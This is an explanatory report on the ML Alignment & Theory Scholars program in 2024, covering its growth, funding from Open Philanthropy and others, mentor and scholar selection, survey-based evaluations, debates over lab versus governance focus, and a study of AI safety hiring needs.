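# The ML Alignment &amp; Theory Scholars program (MATS) in 2024

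## What was MATS, how much did it grow in 2024, and who paid for it?

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) is a research and training program for people entering AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. "ML" stands for machine learning, and "alignment" means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. MATS matches each participant with a mentor who is an established researcher. It ran two programs in 2024, and in each one the participants (then called scholars, now fellows) spent ten weeks in Berkeley, California, doing research under their mentors. Many stayed on for about four months of more independent work. MATS also became a nonprofit corporation that year.

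Most of the scholars' projects fell into four fields. Interpretability researchers study how a neural network produces its behavior, for instance by reverse-engineering the computations inside it. Evaluations test whether an AI system has dangerous capabilities or tendencies, such as a capacity for sophisticated deception. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. AI governance deals with the policies, standards and laws under which companies and governments develop and use AI. MATS organized its Summer 2024 program into tracks that roughly matched these fields, with smaller tracks for value alignment and for cooperative AI, which studies how to prevent conflict among many interacting AI systems.

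### Origins and theory of change

MATS began in late 2021 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group that works on threats to humanity's survival. The first round was a trial with one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. The aim was to increase the number of people working on alignment theory, according to SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. In the last part, each participant took a research post from a set Hubinger had picked, explained it more clearly and extended it.

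SERI opened a second round in spring 2022, with mentors including Beth Barnes, John Wentworth and Stuart Armstrong. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes that round as the first full-scale program, with 31 participants and 7 mentors. The next round, in winter 2022–23, had 58 participants and 17 mentors, according to MATS's *Winter 2023*. MATS includes the trial in its numbering, so the Winter 2023–24 program is MATS 5.0, its spring extension is 5.1, and Summer 2024 is 6.0.

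MATS's theory of change, its account of how the program should lead to its goal, starts from a shortage of experienced researchers with time to teach. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, a review of the fifth program by staff members Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, calls research under an experienced mentor crucial to developing research leads. It repeats MATS's earlier statement that "our limiting constraint is mentor time."

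Two policies follow from that premise. The first is to select scholars very strictly. MATS would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because a weak scholar takes up time that a mentor could have spent on someone else or on research. The staff also believe that most of the value of scholars' future work will come from a few of the most promising people, which makes it worth a lot of effort to distinguish excellent applicants from good ones.

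The second policy is to reduce mentors' workload. MATS supplies the offices, housing, training, events and logistics, and its staff help scholars plan and manage their projects, so mentors can concentrate on technical advice and research direction. Mentors also get help with their research, and practice in mentoring that should make them better research supervisors later. Scholars are supposed to leave ready to join an existing safety organization, found a new one or do research on their own.

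MATS hopes to find and develop depth, breadth and taste in its scholars, three terms that recur in its evaluations. Depth means knowing one specialty well enough to do original research in it. Breadth is familiarity with the field's organizations, research agendas and tools. Taste is judgment about which research questions to take up, which assumptions to test, and when to drop a line of work.

Mentors' survey answers support the premise that mentoring takes time from their other work. Rocket and colleagues report that 95% of them would have made slower progress on their own projects if they had taken one more scholar. Asked how they would have spent the winter without MATS, 74% of respondents said that mentoring had taken time from the same projects they pursued outside the program. These results come from at most 23 mentors and don't measure the value of what they gave up.

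In both the Summer 2023 and winter programs, MATS ran short of money before it had filled every place its mentors offered. In the winter, its executives rationed the places, giving each one to the mentor for whom an additional scholar seemed most valuable. Rocket, Gil and colleagues describe the same rationing in Summer 2023. For the winter, MATS and its partner also cut the scholars' stipend, which let the same budget cover about 18 more people. The winter retrospective elsewhere names both scholar funding and mentor time as bottlenecks, which seems more accurate than naming mentor time alone.

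### The 2024 calendar and the growth in mentors

The winter research phase ran from 8 January to 15 March 2024. The extension began on 1 April with 36 scholars, who worked in London, in Berkeley or remotely. More than half of them used the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared research office. The extension ended on 19 July according to MATS's winter retrospective, but on 25 July according to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. The Summer program began in Berkeley on 17 June and ended on 23 August, so it overlapped with the extension for about five weeks.

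Both 2024 research phases lasted ten weeks, two weeks longer than the one in Summer 2023. The cohorts grew as follows.

| Program | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 (or 20) | 2.7 (or 3.2) |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | about 2.3 |

For the number of winter mentors, 23 is a better figure than 20 because the body of the retrospective lists 23 by name, 7 returning and 16 new. The retrospective's opening gives 20, as does *Winter 2024*, a later MATS page about the same cohort. That page also gives 16 new mentors, which would leave only 4 returning.

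The evidence for Summer 2024 is thinner. The count of about 90 scholars comes from *Matthew Farr*, a MATS profile of one participant that includes a paragraph on his cohort. The mentor count has some outside support, since *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, written by an applicant who turned down a place, also reports 40 mentors to choose from. MATS's home page in the spring named only 24 mentors, but that list was incomplete. It left out Farr's mentors, Sahil K and Sophie Libkind, and named two governance mentors, while the profile counts at least four.

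Between Summer 2023 and Summer 2024, the number of scholars rose by half, while the number of mentors grew more than two and a half-fold. At the Summer 2023 ratio, forty mentors would have taken on 160 scholars, so MATS used most of its new mentors to reduce the number of scholars per mentor and only some to enlarge the cohort. This fits the theory of change reasonably well, since a mentor with two scholars can give each more attention than a mentor with four. Having more mentors also let MATS cover more kinds of research. The staff say they choose mentors to build a "diverse portfolio of research bets," some of which might pay off even if others fail.

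These averages are rough, though. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, took 10 of the winter program's 63 scholars, which leaves about 2.4 for each of the other mentors. Some mentors, such as those from New York University, worked as a team. Listed mentors also do not always supervise anyone. Rocket and colleagues note that one mentor in Summer 2023 found no applicant good enough and accepted nobody.

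Even the smaller cohorts were large relative to the field. Rocket and colleagues estimate that about 500 people worked on technical AI safety research at the time, so a cohort of 60 scholars equaled roughly an eighth of that number. They worry that supporting too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally tilt the whole field toward it.

### Incorporation

In 2024 MATS began operating as MATS Research, an independent charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and could take donations in its own name. Until then, two other organizations had handled most of the money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), another charity, was its fiscal sponsor, which meant it received and administered funds for the program. AI Safety Support paid stipends, in the form of grants, to scholars who completed the program. MATS itself gave scholars housing, office space and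 reimbursement for travel and computing, but no salary or stipend.

MATS's documents differ slightly on when the change took place. *Financial Transparency* places the sponsorship before 2024, the Farr profile places the incorporation with the Summer 2024 cohort, and in spring 2024 the home page still called MATS an initiative supported by BERI. The list of donations shows that BERI sent the new corporation $1,000 on 29 January 2024, perhaps to test the transfer, and $499,000 four days later. Two payments of $500,000 followed in May and June. MATS Research was therefore receiving money during the winter program, and BERI was still passing funds to it until shortly before the summer one.

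### Open Philanthropy and the other funders

Most of the traceable money came from Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which had supported MATS since the trial. For the second cohort, it recommended giving $1,008,127 to BERI, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*. For the third, it recommended giving $2,047,268 to BERI and a further $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support.

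The grants for the 2024 programs followed this division. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists two grants to BERI in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*. Open Philanthropy lists a smaller grant, dated the same month, to AI Safety Support for the winter program. By the following summer, MATS could receive its part of the funding directly. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* and *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* cover the Summer 2024 and Winter 2024–25 programs. Good Ventures also lists two grants from late in the year. *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* allowed up to ten mentors and scholars to continue their research, and *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* paid for the winter 2024–25 cohort's research projects.

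| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 | MATS program | Good Ventures |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Programs 6.0 and 7.0 | Good Ventures |
| June 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Programs 6.0 and 7.0 | Good Ventures |
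| October 2024 | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Extension | Good Ventures |
| December 2024 | MATS Research | $660,000 | Research expenses | Good Ventures |

The six rows add up to about $10.5 million, of which $7.1 million dates from 2024. Not all of the money was for work done in 2024, since programs 6.0 and 7.0 together ran into March 2025.

Other backers named on MATS's home page in spring 2024 were DALHAP Investments, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and several donors who gave through Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. The page gives no amounts for them. The cash gifts that MATS lists for 2024 include $584,000 from Founders Pledge, $70,000 from the Foresight Institute, $44,000 through Vanguard Charitable and $8,365 through Manifund. Anthropic, one of the companies that train the largest AI models, gave an estimated $35,000 in credits for using its models.

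Open Philanthropy accounts for about $4.04 million of the roughly $6.25 million in cash on that list, but the list is too incomplete to show how much MATS depended on it. The list leaves out all funding that went to AI Safety Support, including $3.1 million that Open Philanthropy awarded there in 2024. It also credits $1.5 million to BERI without listing the original donors, and Open Philanthropy was one of BERI's donors for this program. Both gaps suggest that Open Philanthropy's true share was higher than the list implies, though other donors' gifts to the two intermediaries could offset this.

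The dates of the gifts show more clearly how much MATS depended on Open Philanthropy. Before the summer program ended on 23 August, the new corporation had received $3 million from Open Philanthropy, the $1.5 million from BERI and $70,000 from the Foresight Institute. Founders Pledge's contribution, the largest from any other named donor, arrived four months later, on 27 December. Nothing else on the list would have kept a program of 90 people running if Open Philanthropy had declined to renew.

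Open Philanthropy's judgment affected more than MATS's total funding. Rocket and colleagues say that the number of scholars in a program depends on funding, which depends partly on funders' enthusiasm for that program's mentors. MATS could therefore have fewer places if Open Philanthropy disliked a mentor's research agenda. MATS also counted an outside grant as evidence of a project's quality when choosing scholars for the extension. These grants typically came from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grantees include individual researchers.

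### Size and funding in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the cash gifts on MATS's list totaled about $20.9 million, more than three times the 2024 figure. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave about $20.0 million of this, including a single payment of $11,823,980 in July. Some of the increase may be money that would previously have gone to AI Safety Support, if MATS took over costs that AI Safety Support had covered. But the 2025 gifts were still more than twice the 2024 total with AI Safety Support's grants for that year included. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $289,000 and the Cooperative AI Foundation $68,294, so the increase did little to broaden the donor base.

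MATS planned its largest program to date for Summer 2026, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to its *Summer 2026*. That is 1.2 fellows per mentor, a ratio only loosely comparable with 2024's because some fellows joined whole research groups, such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team. MATS also moved from two programs a year to three. The first autumn cohort ran in Berkeley and London from 28 September to 4 December 2026, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organizations and building the field.

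Extensions have become more expensive and longer, going from four months in 2024 to six by default, with the possibility of another six. MATS now arranges $7,680 a month for stipend and housing and $8,000 a month for computing for each extension fellow, or about $94,000 over six months. In spring 2024, MATS counted 213 scholars and 47 mentors since it began. Two years later, it reported over 500 researchers and more than 100 mentors in total.

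## How did the ten-week program work, and what did its evaluation find?

MATS chose the mentors for its winter program before it considered any scholars. Prospective mentors filled in a form, which the MATS executives reviewed. They asked how much the person's research agenda would reduce catastrophic risk from AI, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it could give the field a new direction if one became necessary. They also considered the person's experience, how supporting them would shape the field, and what the person would do without MATS. Rocket and colleagues explain that MATS may add little for a mentor who already has a good supply of university students.

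The 23 winter mentors covered ten research agendas, including mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering neural networks) and agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems). When the executives divided the limited winter places among mentors, they might give an experienced mentor four scholars before giving a new mentor any, but a new mentor's first scholar could be more valuable than an experienced mentor's eighth.

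These decisions depended on the judgment of a few MATS executives. MATS planned an advisory board of senior figures in AI safety for later programs. *MATS mentor selection* describes a team of 12 advisors who reviewed mentors' applications.

### How mentors picked scholars

Mentors chose their own scholars, because MATS considers them the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. The program accepted 63 of 429 applicants (15%), and individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%.

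Applying took a lot of work. Neel Nanda asked candidates to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show him their progress. Another mentor, David Dalrymple, asked candidates for their favorite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a type of mathematical model, and why they preferred it. One Summer 2024 applicant spent 31 hours applying and had nine interviews in one week, according to *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, though most applicants probably spent less time. MATS accepts that demanding applications put off some promising people. Mentors or their teams reviewed their own applicants until summer 2026, when about 2,200 people applied and MATS centralized the first review, according to *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026).

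MATS also hired a testing company, CodeSignal, to measure applicants' general programming ability. It could afford tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take one. Of the accepted scholars, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. This shows that mentors either used the scores or looked for similar skills, but it doesn't show that the test identifies good researchers. Two mentors accepted a disproportionate share of the scholars with lower scores. One of them had turned down an applicant with a perfect score and later told MATS that they wished their applicants had more programming experience. For Summer 2024, MATS bought enough tests to screen applicants before these mentors read their applications.

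Nanda selected scholars more thoroughly, running a remote training phase for 30 candidates from 20 November to 22 December 2023. They spent the first three weeks watching him do research, attending lectures, discussing papers and programming in pairs. They spent the last two weeks on a research sprint, also in pairs, and he made his decisions mainly on the results. Ten candidates advanced to Berkeley, where the accepted pairs continued their sprint projects.

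A month of joint work is much better evidence of research ability than an application form, but selecting people this way meant that 20 did the course without getting a place. Rocket and colleagues think the course was probably worth their time, since many others chose to audit it with no chance of advancing. As far as MATS knows, no auditors completed the sprint. Money was also short. Twenty-four trainees received $4,800 each, and another 15 were unpaid.

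### The stipend cut

AI Safety Support paid scholars $40 an hour in Summer 2023 and $30 an hour in the winter. The reduction followed a survey in which MATS asked alumni how small a stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $2,160 a month ($13.50 an hour for a 40-hour week), including the 35% who would have attended without a stipend. The others needed an average of $3,486 a month ($21.79 an hour). The new rate came to $4,800 a month, which would have been enough for 85% of the alumni.

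MATS concedes that the survey suffers from survivorship bias, because people who found the old stipend too low never became alumni. Alumni also answered knowing how much the program had helped them, which applicants cannot know. Rocket and colleagues reply, correctly, that these caveats would apply at any stipend. But the people most likely to stay away after a pay cut, such as those with well-paid jobs or families to support, are probably underrepresented among alumni. Even among alumni, 15% would have wanted more than the new rate. MATS had heard of one person who would have applied for a higher stipend.

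MATS's estimate that the cut paid for about 18 more places seems to count only stipends. Ten weeks of full-time work cost $12,000 per scholar at the new rate and $16,000 at the old one. At the old rate, the $732,631 that Open Philanthropy awarded AI Safety Support for that winter would have paid for 45 scholars, 18 fewer than the 63 who took part. The 18 extra scholars also needed office space, and most needed housing, so the whole budget probably had to cover more than the estimate implies. *Apply to MATS 8.0* offered scholars the same $12,000 total for Summer 2025.

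### Ten weeks in Berkeley

All but five of the scholars spent at least part of the program at Lighthaven, a renovated inn in Berkeley where they lived and worked. Mentors met their scholars at least once a week, and the median scholar got about two hours a week of a mentor's time. In the first seven weeks, MATS also held weekly group discussions of AI safety strategy, on questions such as how hard alignment is and which government measures would reduce risk. The median scholar went to four. More than half of the scholars would have preferred fewer discussions, so MATS decided to make them opt-in instead of opt-out for future scholars.

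Halfway through the program, each scholar submitted a research plan, which had to describe a risk from AI, explain how research could reduce it, and propose a project to do so. Program alumni graded the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. The program ended with a two-day symposium at which scholars gave ten-minute talks on their research. The audience gave the talks an average score of 86, but it included fellow scholars and MATS staff, who may have scored generously.

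### Research management

In earlier programs, MATS staff offered scholars optional one-on-one meetings about planning, productivity and careers, but rarely met the mentors. Scholars with the same mentor could meet with different staff members, which made it hard for staff to notice problems those scholars shared.

In autumn 2023, MATS tried a different system in London with one mentor, Ethan Perez. A staff member held a compulsory weekly meeting with each of his scholars. The staff member asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing it needed, and whether the scholar had feedback for Perez, then sent Perez a weekly summary of the answers. Perez said these summaries provided "almost all of the value" of his one-on-one check-ins. MATS made this system, called research management, its main form of support for the winter program.

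To estimate the value of the meetings, MATS asked people what size of grant they would have needed instead to be equally well off. It also asked how much more the meetings had helped them accomplish and how many productive hours they had gained over the ten weeks.

| Measure | Scholars (median) | Scholars (average) | Mentors (median) | Mentors (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent grant | $1,000 | $1,711 | $3,000 | $5,900 |
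| Extra work accomplished | 10% | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| Productive hours gained | 10 | 21 | 4 | 8.9 |

The scholars' answers seem inconsistent. Ten hours is only 2.5% of ten 40-hour weeks, yet the median scholar reported accomplishing 10% more. Both answers could be right if the meetings mostly helped scholars choose better things to work on, as several of their comments suggest. But people find such questions hard to answer, so the figures are best read as evidence that most users found the meetings somewhat useful. The mentors' totals imply only about 15 respondents.

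The equivalent grants add up to about $184,000. Rocket and colleagues do not give the cost of the research managers, so it is hard to tell whether the service was worth it. Only 7% of scholars thought their mentor would probably or certainly have provided better support in the same time, and 57% of the mentors who answered said they would probably not have spent that time. This is fairly good evidence that research managers did work that would otherwise have gone undone. Of the mentors who had a research manager, 40% said the managers' main weakness was too little research experience. MATS expected to hire three or four more for Summer 2024 and to look for that experience.

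### What scholars reported

When asked how likely they were to recommend MATS to a friend or colleague, scholars gave an average answer of 9.2 out of 10. They rated their mentors 8.1 on average, and 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of the program. Half of the rest chose the other scholars. This supports MATS's emphasis on mentors, but suggests that bringing dozens of researchers together in one place also mattered a lot.

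To measure learning, MATS had scholars rate their own skills at the start and end of the program. The scales had fixed reference points. For research taste, 5 meant that scholars could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction, and 8 meant that they could usually find and pursue good directions on their own. The average changes, in points on a ten-point scale, were:

| Skill | Average change |
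|---|---|
| Breadth (knowledge of the field's main agendas) | +1.93 |
| Depth (technical skill) | +1.53 |
| Research taste | +1.35 |
| Theory of change (understanding of AI risk and how to reduce it) | +1.25 |

Scholars could not see their first ratings when they gave their second, which made it harder to simply mark themselves higher. Some ratings fell, perhaps because scholars had discovered how much they did not know. If that was common, the averages understate how much scholars learned.

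The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. Many scholars would have learned something that winter anyway. When MATS asked what they would otherwise have been doing, 24% said alignment research on their own and 13% said alignment research with a mentor. The retrospective describes this question both as single-choice and as allowing several answers, so the two groups may overlap. The ratings show that scholars felt more capable after ten weeks, but not how much of that gain was due to MATS.

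The scholars' success with grants is stronger evidence, because outsiders made the decisions. Forty-two scholars applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for money to continue during the extension, and 30 got it. MATS had designed the research plan around the fund's application form, and one of the fund's grantmakers had run a workshop for scholars on how it makes decisions, so the results may partly reflect skill at writing applications. Over the ten weeks, more scholars came to see funding as an obstacle to their careers, and over 60% still named their publication record as one.

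### What mentors reported and forecast

Mentors were less enthusiastic than scholars but still positive, rating their likelihood of recommending MATS to other researchers at 8.2 out of 10 on average. They estimated that the winter program had improved their mentoring by an average of 18% compared with not taking part. Far fewer than expected said it had advanced their research agenda. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to first-time mentors who hoped for too much from ten weeks.

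Midway through the program, mentors rated their scholars between 6.9 and 7.4 on average on the same four skills. They did this only once, so their ratings cannot measure improvement. Mentors tended to rate scholars higher than the scholars rated themselves, which shows that the scholars were not simply overrating themselves.

Mentors also said what they thought each scholar was likely to be able to achieve within a year. They assessed 56 scholars:

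| Achievement | Scholars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First-author paper at a top conference | 43 | 77% |
| Job offer from an AI lab's safety team | 23 | 41% |
| Founding a new AI safety research organization | 9 | 16% |

Mentors were asked what scholars could achieve "if they wanted to," so a scholar who never wrote a paper would not prove a mentor wrong. The mentors had also picked these scholars themselves and had reason to think well of them. But they had seen the scholars work for weeks, and many knew what a good paper or a successful job candidate looks like. The forecasts are probably most useful for comparing the outcomes, since mentors thought most scholars could write a paper but few could start a new organization. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 75% of those who continued into the spring extension published something, but that includes blog posts and code,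 a much lower bar than a first-author paper at a top conference.

### The dispute over scaling labs and governance

Before a career fair in the winter program, MATS asked scholars which organizations they most wanted to meet. Twenty-three answered, and their top three choices were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. When Rocket and colleagues published the results, commenters argued about whether MATS was training too many people for scaling labs, the companies that build the largest AI models, and too few for governance.

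Akash, a commenter who worked in AI policy, suspected that most scholars could do more good outside the AI labs' alignment teams, for example at the British and American governments' AI safety institutes, the independent evaluator METR, or new organizations. Akash accepted that the alignment teams needed good people, but thought the labs were popular enough and paid well enough to attract them, whereas governance was badly neglected. Akash also argued that MATS could influence the mix of interests among its scholars, since it selected both the mentors and the scholars. Another fellowship, ERA, was giving two-thirds of its places to governance and technical governance.

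Ryan Kidd, a co-founder of MATS, replied that most scholars worked in fields where the labs had world-leading teams. Interpretability made up 44% of the winter's research, and another 17% was on oversight and control, where control means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Kidd also pointed out that the survey was about whom to invite to a career fair, not where scholars should work, and that new organizations were having trouble raising money. These points explain the survey result well, but they don't address Akash's main point, because MATS had chosen that mix of research.

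Kidd's account of MATS's efforts to recruit governance mentors is more persuasive. For Summer 2023, MATS approached seven researchers in governance and strategy, and only one was interested. It tried again for the winter with little success. For the next two programs it contacted 25 people, and seven more governance researchers expressed interest. Kidd thought that other fellowships were already using most of the available mentors, and that some mentors might not want to be associated with the alignment community in Berkeley. He also said that funding did not limit MATS's summer plans. This suggests that MATS could not have copied ERA's mix quickly. But some of the difficulty came from the kind of program MATS was, and Kidd said it was considering forms less tied to the Berkeley community.

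Nanda, who acknowledged his bias as a Google DeepMind employee, defended the scholars' preferences. He argued that whoever builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) should have an excellent alignment team. Some research requires direct access to the most advanced models, and he thought the labs were also better places for people early in their careers to learn engineering. He was skeptical of inexperienced researchers founding organizations because it is so hard to succeed. This is a strong case against pushing scholars to start organizations. It is less relevant to whether MATS should have recruited different scholars, which is roughly what Akash replied.

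Kidd granted that some scholars might want lab jobs partly for money or status, but said that mentors had rated the median scholar 8 out of 10 for "value alignment," or commitment to reducing risk from AI, and had given 85% of scholars at least a 6. Another commenter objected that these ratings offered little reassurance, because many of the mentors worked at scaling labs or closely with them and so had made the same career choice themselves.

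Kidd responded that mentors at scaling labs rated their scholars 7.3 on average, while other mentors rated theirs 8.0. Of the scholars rated 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a scaling lab, compared with 27% of those rated higher. Kidd thought lab mentors were probably both stricter judges and more likely to have less committed scholars. The commenter found the second explanation much more likely.

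These numbers are inconclusive because lab mentors and other mentors didn't rate the same scholars, and because the numbers are very small. If mentors rated about 56 scholars, as they did for the career forecasts, only about eight scored 5 or lower, and five of those had lab mentors. The breakdown is evidence against the idea that lab mentors inflated their own scholars' ratings. It doesn't address the deeper objection that someone who has chosen to work at a lab may not see a scholar's wish to do the same as a warning sign.

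### The plan for Summer 2024

MATS had already concluded that the winter program included too much interpretability. Interpretability featured in 52% of the final talks, above the 44% share Kidd gave for scholars' research. In the comments, he gave the shares MATS intended for the summer. The last row of the table is the remainder after the other three.

| Research area | Winter 2023–24 | Planned for Summer 2024 |
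|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% |
| Evaluations and demonstrations of AI capabilities | 18% | 17% |
| Everything else | 21% | 21% |

Nearly all of the planned change was a shift from interpretability to oversight and control, both technical fields in which the labs were strong. The share for everything else, including governance, stayed the same. Because the summer cohort was larger, the number of scholars working on interpretability would still have risen, from about 28 in the winter to about 32 (35% of a cohort of 90). The number working on oversight and control would have roughly doubled, from 11 to 24.

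The retrospective promised at least two mentors in technical governance for the summer. By the time of the dispute, Kidd counted four in governance, or six including two who worked mainly on value alignment. Four would be a tenth of the summer's 40 mentors, which was a real change for a program that had focused almost exclusively on technical research, but far less than Akash wanted.

MATS does not appear to have published a retrospective of the Summer 2024 program like the one for the winter, so it is unclear how closely the cohort followed this plan or how scholars and mentors rated the program. MATS had said that the summer's results would influence whether it continued to support technical governance. It evidently kept some commitment to governance more broadly, since it now lists governance among its main subjects, alongside alignment, interpretability and security.

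## What did MATS learn about the people AI safety teams wanted to hire?

During the winter program, MATS staff began asking AI safety organizations what kinds of people they most wanted to hire. The staff held 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours. The interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. The results came out on 24 May 2024 in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues ("yams" is the lead author's username).

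All the interviewees spoke anonymously, and MATS describes its findings as a "distilled consensus" without attributing views to any person or organization. It left out governance organizations because it wasn't confident it had enough data on them.

The project began as a check on the common claim that AI safety mainly lacked research leaders. yams and colleagues found the claim "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate." It applied mostly to mid-sized organizations that needed more people to share leadership, and even they often cared more about people skills than original ideas. Most smaller organizations already had plenty of ideas from their founders or senior advisors. Most employers wanted people to carry out research that someone else had planned, which was slightly awkward for MATS because it hoped to develop research leads.

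### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

The report sorts safety workers into three types. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to current experiments. Most can run experiments, but they choose which ones to run based on their own theoretical models. The report's examples are the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner. New Connectors usually take a long time to produce anything useful, because they must first absorb many ways of thinking about the problem.

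Iterators are experimentalists who work fast and use each result to choose the next test. The main example is Ethan Perez, with whom MATS first tried research management. The others are Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks. Inexperienced Iterators may take on a project just because they have heard it is useful. Experienced ones can predict how an experiment will turn out and already know which one they will run when computers are next free.

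Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are best at communicating or at managing people and projects. MATS names no individual Amplifiers, but says they make up most of the staff at organizations that build the field, including its own.

Few people fit only one type, and experienced researchers are especially hard to classify. With that caveat, these were the preferences MATS reported:

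| Employer or funder | Preference |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at scaling labs | Iterators over Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators over machine learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers over Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators over Connectors |

The labs' safety teams had a backlog of experiments to run, and also had questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They most wanted experienced Iterators who could both run experiments and design new ones. They also required very strong programming skills, since many developers would struggle with a codebase as large as Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

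Most of the smallest organizations existed to pursue one Connector's ideas, and they wanted people to test those ideas. Usually they had too little money to hire managers, and their founders could manage a small team themselves. Organizations began to have a strong need for Amplifiers at around 20 employees. That is the middle of the 10-to-30 band, so an organization of 12 may have had more in common with the smaller ones.

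MATS partly inferred the ranking for independent research. Funders said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in a few established research directions, instead of many speculative new agendas. From this, yams and colleagues concluded that funders would prefer applicants to think like Iterators. Academics also mainly wanted Iterators, but valued Connectors more than the labs or small organizations did. They were especially interested in work connecting the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to older ideas in AI.

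### Impact, tractability and neglectedness

To turn these preferences into priorities, yams and colleagues considered each type's impact (how valuable it is), tractability (how easily training can produce more people of that type), and neglectedness (how little of that training already happens). They looked first at the general labor market, to see whom AI safety could recruit from outside, and then at the field itself.

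| Type | Recruiting from outside | Development | Demand in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Nearly impossible | Slow and costly | Low, except for people with a strong record |
| Iterator | Possible, but may take six months or more of training | Fairly quick for people with proven technical ability | High at most organizations |
| Amplifier | Often possible with little background in AI safety | Mostly through work experience elsewhere | High, especially as organizations grow |

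Connectors are hard to train because people get better at reasoning about AI safety mainly by doing a lot of it, preferably with experts, who have little time. Universities and companies train many Iterators, but not always with the right balance of research judgment and coding speed.

Amplifiers should have been the easiest to find, since management skills transfer well between fields, but too few were coming from outside AI safety and too few researchers were moving into management. MATS suggested reaching out to more professionals in other fields or teaching management skills to people already interested in AI safety.

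This analysis uses employers' interest as its main evidence of impact within AI safety, so it can help show which kinds of demand are hardest to meet, but not whether employers want the right people.

### Why few employers wanted new Connectors

Many people who applied to MATS and similar programs hoped to become Connectors, but few organizations wanted to hire them. The founders of small organizations already had an agenda, and even a famous Connector could be a poor fit if an organization's leaders did not share the Connector's ideas. Interviewees also doubted the quality of many newcomers' thinking. When asked whether another "big ideas" person would help, one replied, "The ideas would have to be really good." Some Connectors base their work on theories of superintelligence that nobody can yet test, which makes their ideas harder for employers to judge.

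Several growing organizations were looking for a manager who also had a strong research vision, but thought that people with vision tended to be worse at compromise. They prioritized people skills because the job required cooperation and the existing leaders could supply the vision.

Connectors were also hard to identify. The most widely accepted method was for several experts to talk with a candidate, usually over weeks. MATS thought Iterators were much easier to identify, using their papers, code and timed programming tests. One commenter objected that people can game all of these measures and that speed is not what makes a senior engineer good. Someone replying on MATS's behalf largely agreed.

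MATS decided to favor Iterators when selecting scholars, because they were comparatively easy to identify, train and place, and could often fill Connector roles once they had enough experience. It also planned to avoid selection methods that might screen out Amplifiers. For Connectors, it planned to provide regular contact with experts and put less weight on short-term output, treating the program more as a residency than a bootcamp.

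The plan for Connectors was the hardest to carry out in a ten-week program. MATS acknowledges that it relies on choosing applicants who are already "90 percent of the way there," and it is least able to choose Connectors that way. The winter program's deadlines for a research plan and a final talk also suited Iterators better. MATS had already decided to hold fewer optional events and do more to meet scholars' individual needs, which may have helped. It made that decision because attendance at seminars and discussions fell as scholars became absorbed in their research.

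### Did employers' demand show what the field needed?

MATS first published the report as *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*. One commenter objected that this title confused what existing teams wanted with what the world needed to solve alignment. The commenter thought current approaches were unlikely to succeed, so talented newcomers should look for new ones. In the commenter's view, reports like this discouraged them from trying.

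Ryan Kidd, who edited the report, replied that "talent needs" meant openings for jobs and funding, and that MATS was describing those openings without claiming they were the right ones. Newcomers who pursued theory outside the dominant approaches would find few mentors, jobs or grants, and Kidd thought misleading them about that would benefit nobody. MATS noted the scarcity of such openings in a footnote and later changed the title.

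Kidd is right that newcomers need accurate information about the job market. But MATS also used employers' preferences to decide what kinds of scholars to favor, and that requires some reason to think the employers are right. Another commenter imagined a field with 10,000 people in mechanistic interpretability and 10 in agent foundations. Most of the jobs, funding and ideas for further work would be in interpretability, whether or not it was the better approach. A program that followed demand would train still more interpretability researchers.

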